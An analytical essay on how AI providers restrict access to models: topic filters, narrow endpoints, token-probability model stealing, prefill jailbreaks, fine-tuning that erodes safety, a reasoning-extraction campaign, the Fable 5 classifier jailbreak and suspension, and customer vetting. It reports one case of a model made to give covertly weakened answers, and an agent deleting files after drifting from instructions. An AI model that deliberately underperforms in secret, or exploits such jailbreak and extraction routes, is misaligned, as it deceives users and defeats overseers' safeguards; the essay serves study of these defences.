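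Other systems, such as the customer-support agent described in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), filter both input and output. The agent's input filters block requests about products it isn't meant to handle, questions about internal processes, and any message that isn't in English. The language rule makes the agent easier to control and test, but customers who don't write English can't use it.

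The main model can't overrule a topic check, because the server withholds any answer that fails it. But the check is usually also a model, and it can make mistakes. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that models acting as judges often preferred answers that obeyed the user but broke the system prompt. On one group of such conflicts, most did significantly worse than random guessing. Judging only whether an answer is about tourism is easier, but a question disguised well enough to mislead the main model may also mislead the check.

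Conversations also change subject for good reasons. *Don't Shoot The Breeze* (2026) proposes using a small model to check whether each new sentence continues the conversation. A customer who asks to order a pizza while discussing a refund is clearly off topic. But a customer who mentions a hospital stay may be explaining why they missed the return deadline, and a check that looks at one message at a time could easily block them.

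All these limits require someone to decide what the product is for. A car dealer or a tourist office can do that, but a company that sells general access to a model has no single topic to check requests against. It can enforce a narrow purpose only on its own narrow products. Anyone with an ordinary API key can still call the same model without the dealer's prompt, tools or filters.

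## Endpoints that leave functions out

A provider can go further than filtering a general-purpose model by leaving a function out of the API altogether. A prompt may get a chatbot to ignore its instructions, but it can't make a server run a function that the server doesn't offer.

### Face recognition for celebrities only

In late 2018 Google's cloud division decided not to sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the policy questions. 9to5Google's *Google Cloud unveils facial ‘Celebrity Recognition’ API that follows AI Principles* contrasts this with Microsoft and Amazon, whose services privacy activists had criticised. In October 2019 Google released a much narrower tool that helped film studios and broadcasters find well-known actors and athletes in their archives.

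When a customer sent an image to Google's celebrity recognition service, Google's server compared any face in it with a gallery that Google had put together. According to Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition*, a match returned the person's name, an identifier and the position of the face. Barnes and Schwartz (2019) explain in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* that the gallery covered thousands of people and that customers could not add anyone to it, even for private use. Celebrities could ask Google to remove them.

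A police force could not have used this endpoint to identify an unknown protester, and Google did not have to work out what the police wanted or whether they were telling the truth. Google's software could presumably have compared any two faces, but the API gave customers no way to request that.

The list gave less protection to the people on it. A stalker could have used the same endpoint to look for an actor in other people's holiday photos. Google allowed only professionally produced material, but a server can't reliably determine who took a picture or why. Google therefore also reviewed each customer by hand, admitted only established media companies and their partners, and added special terms of service. While designing the product, Google had commissioned BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, to assess the risks.

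Google's restraint also did not limit what other companies sold. Amazon already had a celebrity detector, as VentureBeat noted, and its Rekognition service let customers search for faces in collections they supplied. Google Cloud shut down celebrity recognition in its image API on 16 September 2025, after a year's notice.

### How much a reply can carry

Suppose a company offers an endpoint that sorts customers' emails into "refund", "delivery" and "other". It can return only three replies, so each one contains very little information. Information is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an endpoint has *N* possible replies, each reply carries at most log₂(*N*) bits, so the email sorter's limit is log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits.

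A chat endpoint has a far higher limit. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of that size, a reply of 500 tokens carries at most:

500 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 500 × 16.6 ≈ 8,300 bits

This is an upper bound, calculated for illustration. Most sequences of 500 tokens are gibberish, and real sentences are partly predictable. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, a reply of this length would carry about 2,000 bits, still over 1,000 times as much as the email sorter can return.

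Nobody can get a phishing email or malware out of the email sorter, because each reply carries too little information to contain one. Asking repeatedly wouldn't help much, because it would take more than 5,000 replies to reach 8,300 bits, and each would only be a judgement about an email the customer had supplied. The same arithmetic may explain why OpenAI's old caps on the length of GPT-3's outputs had little effect on policy violations. Cutting a reply from 500 tokens to 250 leaves a limit of over 4,000 bits, which is enough for a spam message.

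An endpoint that answered only whether two photographs showed the same person would return one bit per request, but it could still be very useful to a secret police force. So a narrow output doesn't make an endpoint safe unless its function is also narrow. Google restricted the function by choosing which faces the server could recognise.

The email sorter also can't answer the customer, explain why it chose "refund", or properly handle a complaint about two things at once. If the company later wants summaries, the provider has to build another endpoint or let the model write freely. A narrow endpoint can be a good choice for a job that is known in advance and repeated thousands of times, but it is a poor choice for a provider whose customers keep finding uses it didn't plan for.

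### Probabilities, opening words and fine-tuning

A provider that sells free text can still withhold other functions, such as access to token probabilities. Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers apply biases that made chosen tokens more or less likely. Developers used these functions to judge how confident a model was or to keep its answers in a particular format. These functions also revealed much more information than the text alone. Five probabilities, each a 32-bit number, could carry a total of 160 bits per token, nearly ten times the most that the token itself could carry.

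Carlini's team showed that some of this information was about the model's own weights. For under $20, they recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, along with the models' width, a dimension that roughly indicates total size. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they kept secret at OpenAI's request, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had given permission, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

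One layer is a small part of a model and can't do anything by itself. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. Even so, they were the first to extract precise information of this kind from a deployed language model, and they did it using documented functions that looked harmless.

OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues discuss several possible defences, most of which have drawbacks for honest customers. Removing biases would be simplest, but developers use them to control a model's output and to imitate fine-tuning. Replacing them with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses. Forbidding biases and probabilities in the same request would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding random noise would make the probabilities less useful to everyone. An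 attacker can open several accounts, so limits on queries would work only if the provider pooled records from all its users, which would create a privacy risk.

Some APIs also let customers write the opening of the model's answer, which the model then continued. This helped keep the model in character or start its answer in the right data format, but it also gave users partial control over text that the provider expected the model to write. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that the function made Claude models much easier to jailbreak. Anthropic dropped it with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the API now rejects such requests for that model. Most developers probably lost little, because they could get reliable formatting from a separate function that holds answers to a fixed structure.

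Fine-tuning is harder to leave out because customers pay for it. Shevlane saw an advantage of cloud access in letting users make authorised changes to a model without giving them the model itself. But it can be hard to predict what a change will do. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that customers could cheaply undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's API. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened it somewhat.

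OpenAI was already screening customers' training data at the time. When it extended fine-tuning to GPT-4 in November 2023, it started with an experimental programme that developers had to apply for. Screening can catch openly harmful examples, but it can't do much about the damage from harmless ones. A provider can find that damage only by testing the finished model.

### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models reason in writing before they answer. When OpenAI released o1, its first such model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of this reasoning and hid the original. OpenAI cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding it. The company also wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, which meant not training the model to make that text presentable.

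The competitive reason is that a worked solution teaches a student more than the bare answer does. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI has since tested this by training models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from the exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries.

Some customers receive the exact reasoning, but in encrypted form. Their software sends it back with the next request, so the model can continue from where it stopped without OpenAI having to store the text in between.

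On 30 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract this protected reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026), activity was low until 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts that matched the pattern. OpenAI fully disrupted the campaign on 28 July, and its investigation found related activity across more than 15,000 users.

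OpenAI said the operators had got its models to reproduce protected reasoning in readable form. The operators did not break the encryption, and OpenAI said they had not compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations. A model has to read its own reasoning to use it, just as a DVD player has to decrypt a film to play it, and the same model then writes to the customer.

OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this and was unsure whether all the activity was connected. The 16,000 figure is the number of attempts, so it doesn't show how much reasoning the operators collected.

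OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. It also closed a route that let someone who already held another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents, and it added checks that withhold answers that might expose reasoning. In August, outside researchers published a study of a similar weakness in Claude, Gemini and GPT models. They warned that the hidden reasoning can contain hazardous information even when the visible answer is a refusal, so a leak could defeat a safeguard as well as help a competitor.

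In February, Anthropic described attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), listed reasoning extraction among the tactics of Chinese developers.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes further defences. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, 16,000 attempts would succeed about 8,640 times against the older model and 32 times against the newer. Real attackers will adapt, so the improvement may be smaller in practice. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives a comparable early estimate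 of a roughly 90 to 99% reduction in the data that distillers harvest. Gains of this size would make copying much more expensive but would not prevent it altogether.

Some of this protection inconveniences honest customers. If they edit an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's API now discards the reasoning that followed it, and the model may have to redo the work. O'Shei objects more generally that users are charged for reasoning they can't read. Someone who runs an AI agent may need that text to notice that the agent has stopped following instructions, ideally before it deletes files. A summary will often be enough, but it can leave out the one odd step that would have revealed the problem. The provider can monitor the full reasoning itself, though a customer whose files are at risk has more reason to look for that step.

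### What outside auditors lose

Auditors have a stronger complaint, because many of the restricted functions help them find out whether a model is safe. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send requests and read answers will miss problems. Auditors who can also examine a model's internal calculations or fine-tune it can run more powerful tests and better explain what they find. The paper also recommends giving auditors access to material outside the model, such as documentation and details of the training data.

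Token probabilities can help auditors measure behavior that is too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every million tries. An auditor who collects 10,000 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With full access to the probabilities, the auditor could supply that answer and calculate how likely the model was to write it. Fine-tuning can help show whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon is able to do so, because further training can bring out an ability that refusals conceal. A hidden ability would matter if someone stole the model or found a reliable jailbreak.

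A provider can restrict a function for the public and still offer it to vetted researchers. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published studies and interviewed researchers to find out what access their work required. They recommended dedicated research APIs with more functions than the commercial ones. Shevlane had similarly suggested that academics could test the inner workings of a private model without receiving a copy. Casper's team adds that auditors could work in secure facilities or under legal agreements, as they do in other industries with secrets to protect.

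Vetting researchers would keep most of the benefit of a restricted endpoint, because a few dozen supervised researchers are much easier to watch than millions of customers. But the company usually chooses who examines it. Carlini's team tested its attack on five OpenAI models because those were the only production models it had advance permission to test, and some of its members worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An outsider on worse terms with OpenAI might not have got permission.

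Deeper access has become more common for a few specialist organisations. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read GPT-5's reasoning when METR evaluated the model in 2025. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI that July. It commits its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to giving evaluators adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes raw outputs, reasoning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

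In late 2026, an academic with an ordinary account still has no standard way to get any of this from the leading companies. Outsiders can find serious faults without it, as the August study of encrypted reasoning showed. But research that depends on a model's internals mostly has to use open-weight models, and its results may not hold for the stronger models that companies keep on their own servers.

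## Filtering requests by content: one model released as two products

A provider that sells free text can check what each request is about and decide whether its strongest model should answer, though it can't leave a subject out of its API the way Google left ordinary people out of its celebrity gallery. Anthropic tried filtering requests this way on a large scale on 9 June 2026, when it released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safety classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, offered only to vetted organisations.

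Those organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had been giving cyber defenders and providers of critical software an earlier model, Mythos Preview, since April. Models of this class are extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had waited to offer such abilities to everyone until its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and that these safeguards were now robust enough.

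### How a flagged request reaches a weaker model

Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 in two stages, according to SC Media. The first stage checks Fable's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. A classifier then examines the exchange. If the classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, at the time Anthropic's next most capable model, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers can choose to receive a refusal instead.

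At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said that in the rest, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But the rate varied widely between users. Anthropic rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would see notices constantly, while a web designer might never see one. It had found that models of this class could predict, better than specialised models, how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 quickly with a filter it knew was too broad.

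Rerouting makes a false alarm less harmful, because someone who asks a harmless question still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which is usually much better than no answer. But an attacker may also get some help from Opus. CyberScoop noted that Opus's cybersecurity skills were still impressive, though Anthropic described it as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview". Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards and may refuse a plainly criminal request. Fable's classifiers therefore mainly withhold the abilities that Opus lacks.

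In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad but defended the trade-off. He argued that Anthropic would not sell an unrestricted Mythos to the public, so the alternative to Fable was using Opus all the time. That seems right, and it means that even a security researcher whose questions all go to Opus is no worse off than before the launch.

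Anthropic at first hid one safeguard from users, which made Fable 5 give deliberately weaker answers when people asked for help building cutting-edge AI models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of launch. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust against users' probing, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would send these requests to Opus 4.8 too, notifying the user each time.

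Anthropic's point about probing applies to all its visible classifiers, since an attacker learns from each notice that the last wording failed. But secrecy would have been worse for honest customers, who might have relied on a deliberately weakened answer because they couldn't tell it from the model's best work.

### The safety margin

A classifier has to separate safe requests from dangerous ones, and it will make mistakes in both directions. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a post published after the model's return in July, Anthropic described four classes of cybersecurity request:

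| Class | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
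| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow it, though the margin will catch some by mistake |

The margin consists mostly of requests from the low-risk class, plus some benign ones. If the classifier judges a harmful request to be somewhat safer than it is, it will probably still block the request, because the request will fall inside the margin. The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may get help with a low-risk task but still be unable to get ransomware.

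Security professionals noticed the margin immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so this was a false alarm by the company's own standards.

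One boundary in this scheme will be hard for any classifier to apply. Searching for a software flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find it, and low-risk if they could. A classifier can't determine this from the request alone, because people often can't tell how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The boundary also moves every time another company releases a better model.

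### Why most alarms are false

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, that 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and that its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 100 harmful requests, it flags 99 and misses 1.
- Of the 999,900 harmless requests, it flags 9,999.

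The classifier has flagged 10,098 requests, and fewer than 1% of them are harmful. More generally, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = *cp* ÷ (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If the provider reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the classifier flags about 1,000 harmless requests along with the same 99 harmful ones. This is a big improvement, but still only about 9% of alarms are real. Catching more of the harmful requests would barely change this, because the classifier misses only one.

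Partly because of these numbers, rerouting is a better response to a single flag than closing the account. In the first version of the example, if each request came from a different person, a provider that banned everyone it flagged would ban about 100 innocent people for every guilty one. To justify a ban, a provider needs more evidence, such as a series of suspicious requests from one account. One reason Anthropic gave for keeping 30 days of records on Fable 5 is that some attacks only become visible across many requests.

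A low false-alarm rate can also be more annoying than it sounds. If a programmer sends 50 requests in a session and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the programmer has a 39% chance of getting at least one. At 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. In practice, false alarms cluster around certain subjects, so most people would see fewer and a security engineer would see many more.

### Nineteen days offline

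Anthropic had tested Fable 5 heavily before its release. It was mainly looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour instead of one narrow task. Outsiders in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding faults, searched for over 1,000 hours without finding one. Another outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

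The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that it probably couldn't rule out such jailbreaks completely. It hoped to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into doing security work that its classifiers were supposed to block. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called officials in the Trump administration to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

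At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that the directive came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and that a source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

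People of a dozen nationalities may share one company's API account. In a note on the directive, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they now needed controls for such accounts. Shevlane had counted easy revocation as an advantage of structured access, but in this case the government decided when to revoke access, and every customer lost it because of one report.

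Anthropic objected to the recall the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The letter had given no details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic added that recalling models over findings like this one would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

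Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time. Occasionally Fable 5 may still reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Poireault (2026) also highlighted the 99% figure in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The figure covers only the technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to block, so it is a poor guide to how well the classifier would handle a new technique.

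Anthropic said that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is a serious drawback for a model that many customers buy to write software. If the false-alarm rate in the example above rose from 1% to 1.5%, the classifier would flag about 5,000 more harmless requests and catch at most one more harmful one.

### Had the safeguard failed?

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that Fable 5 was supposed to be the safe version, with guardrails to keep people from using it for cyberattacks, and that someone had got round them within days. Readers' comments connect the post to a claim by Pliny the Liberator, who is known for jailbreaking new models, and not to Amazon's report. If two separate parties could do this so quickly, criminals might manage it too,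 and they would have no reason to report it.

Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique hadn't unlocked anything dangerous. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. The company said the request had fallen inside the safety margin and that the work was routine for defenders. It added that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

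Axios' sources gave a more alarming account, saying Amazon had reached parts of the model that posed a national security threat. Anthropic chose which models to compare and badly wanted its product back, but its account is more specific and fits better with what happened next. If the report had revealed a general way to use Mythos's hacking skills, the government probably would not have been satisfied with a classifier aimed mainly at one technique. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

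The claim about universal jailbreaks is weaker than it sounds. When Anthropic made it on 30 June, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days, so the claim rested largely on tests by people Anthropic had invited or rewarded. These tests totalled thousands of hours, but criminals would have much longer, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

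The classifiers failed to block some requests that Anthropic had set them to block, but nothing in Anthropic's description of the Amazon case suggests that this gave the public access to Mythos-level hacking. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that Pliny seemed to have needed every trick he knew, along with experience that hardly anyone else has. The safeguards probably stop nearly all casual misuse and make determined users work much harder. They can't reliably prevent all misuse, partly because an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

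### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious Amazon's finding was. Security specialists already rate ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), is based on four scores:

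1. **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
2. **Breadth** is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the technique works. If it works on only one software flaw, it scores zero.
3. **Ease of weaponisation** measures how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
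4. **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

The total determines a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, but not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0, however broad or easy to use.

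Anthropic illustrates the last rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Jailbreaking a model to find it then would have been serious, assuming, as the draft does, that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now be CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

That technique would also score at or near zero if Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate. Anthropic benefits from a scale on which the finding behind its suspension is trivial, but the principle is reasonable because attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

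A bigger problem with the scale is that new models keep raising the baseline. Suppose four companies take turns releasing models, each slightly better at hacking than the last and each with a classifier that some harmful requests get past. Every jailbreak would score low on capability gain, because it would offer attackers only a little more than the previous company's model. But after four releases, attackers could be far more capable than when they started. The scale could be used to identify the worst individual jailbreaks, but someone would also need to track the baseline.

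Anthropic said it would start work on a fix immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It also set up a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It planned to monitor the most important reporting channels around the clock.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Over the following months, Anthropic announced several reductions in false alarms, starting with biology, where it had been most restrictive. The biology classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on them. On 7 August, Anthropic reported that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic had checked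 that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful material and on research with both good and bad uses.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 noted that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, and that the company had seen no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

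Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it is 55% less likely than Fable 5.1 to block a safe prompt. Fable 5.2 still sends most questions about research biology, and many about cybersecurity, to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. In the earlier example, a 55% reduction would bring 9,999 false alarms down to about 4,500. If the classifier still caught 99 harmful requests, about 1 alarm in 46 would be real.

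A provider can reduce false alarms by improving its classifier, or by narrowing the safety margin and letting more harmful requests through. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests each version misses on the same test. Sending requests to a newer fallback model involves a similar trade-off. If Opus 5 gives better answers than Opus 4.8, honest users lose less when the classifier wrongly flags their requests, but attackers may also get more help.

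Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are still the same model. Organisations can apply for Mythos through programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. These programmes probably help professional security testers more than any improvement to the classifiers could, since much of the testers' everyday work is in the high-risk class that Anthropic wants Fable to block. Anthropic then has to restrict Mythos to approved people, which can also fail, as it did in April when unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview.

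## Approved customers, shared credentials and resale

If a provider can't tell from a request whether someone wants to fix a software flaw or exploit it, it can consider who is asking, as Anthropic does for Mythos and OpenAI does for its cybersecurity models. The provider usually decides whether to approve a customer based on an application and some documents. It then identifies the customer on each request by checking a credential, such as an API key or a login. If someone else can use that credential, even careful vetting does little to control who uses the model.

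### What a provider checks and what a credential proves

A provider can try to verify a customer's identity, organisation, country and purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. It asks only when a particular use or a warning sign triggers a check. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to do this. A co-founder of a Beijing start-up told Osawa, in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, that he lost access to Claude Code soon after the policy began, though he didn't know whether the policy was the reason.

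Anthropic uses phone numbers, payment cards and billing addresses to establish a customer's country. Since September 2025 it has also refused any business more than 50% owned by companies based in an unsupported region such as China, wherever the business operates. This closed a route to access that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms had used.

An applicant's purpose is the hardest of these to verify. A provider can check identity by comparing a face with a passport, but it has no similar way to check what someone plans to do. It can ask what applicants do for a living and whether clients pay them to test security. The answers are useful, but they are indirect evidence and only cover the past.

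An approved customer then gets a credential, such as an API key. An ordinary API key is a string of characters that the server accepts from anyone who sends it, so it proves only that the sender has the key. A customer can lend it or rent it out, and a thief can copy it.

Theft and lending of credentials need different remedies. To prevent theft, a provider can require a login with a physical security key or a passkey, which works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything reusable. It can also accept requests only from registered network addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber. Neither measure prevents lending, because an approved user can log in from a registered address and enter someone else's questions.

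### Whom the companies and the government approved

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 April that they included Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June Anthropic invited another 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and telecoms companies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

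Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* states that a successful attack on the code of any of these partners could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion selects customers by how badly they need protection, which is little evidence of whether their staff can be trusted. It is probably a fair substitute for a test of trust, since a water company has no obvious reason to attack anyone and a lot to lose from a scandal. But it leaves out small security firms and independent researchers.

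Many of those people could apply to Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program, which offered vetted security professionals models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the programme would now have three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1 and later models. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), says that Anthropic merged Glasswing into the programme and that only certain vetted US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 until then.

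Higher tiers in Anthropic's programme have fewer blocked requests and stricter checks. The first, Defense Access, covers work such as monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malware, and individual researchers can apply. Penetration testing, in which a client pays a team to break into its systems, requires the second tier, Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. The third tier is Specialized Access. Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data. Members of the Defense tier must also adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. Anthropic evidently considers an ordinary key too weak a proof of identity for this work.

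Enterprise customers can also use the newest version, Mythos 5.2, through Claude Security, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos costs the same as Fable, so Anthropic doesn't charge approved customers extra for fewer safeguards.

OpenAI opened its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only group. Each approval covers only one model and one product, so a borrowed or stolen credential gives less access than one that covered everything.

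ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported on 26 June that OpenAI was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI didn't name them, so outsiders couldn't tell what they had in common. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of up to 30 days before a release, but officials had not finished working out the details.

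OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The company accepted a phased release partly because it was unsure what people could do by combining the model with other tools. It said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" and expected to widen access within weeks. OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models and reviews GPT-6 Cyber customers itself.

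### Outsiders inside Mythos Preview

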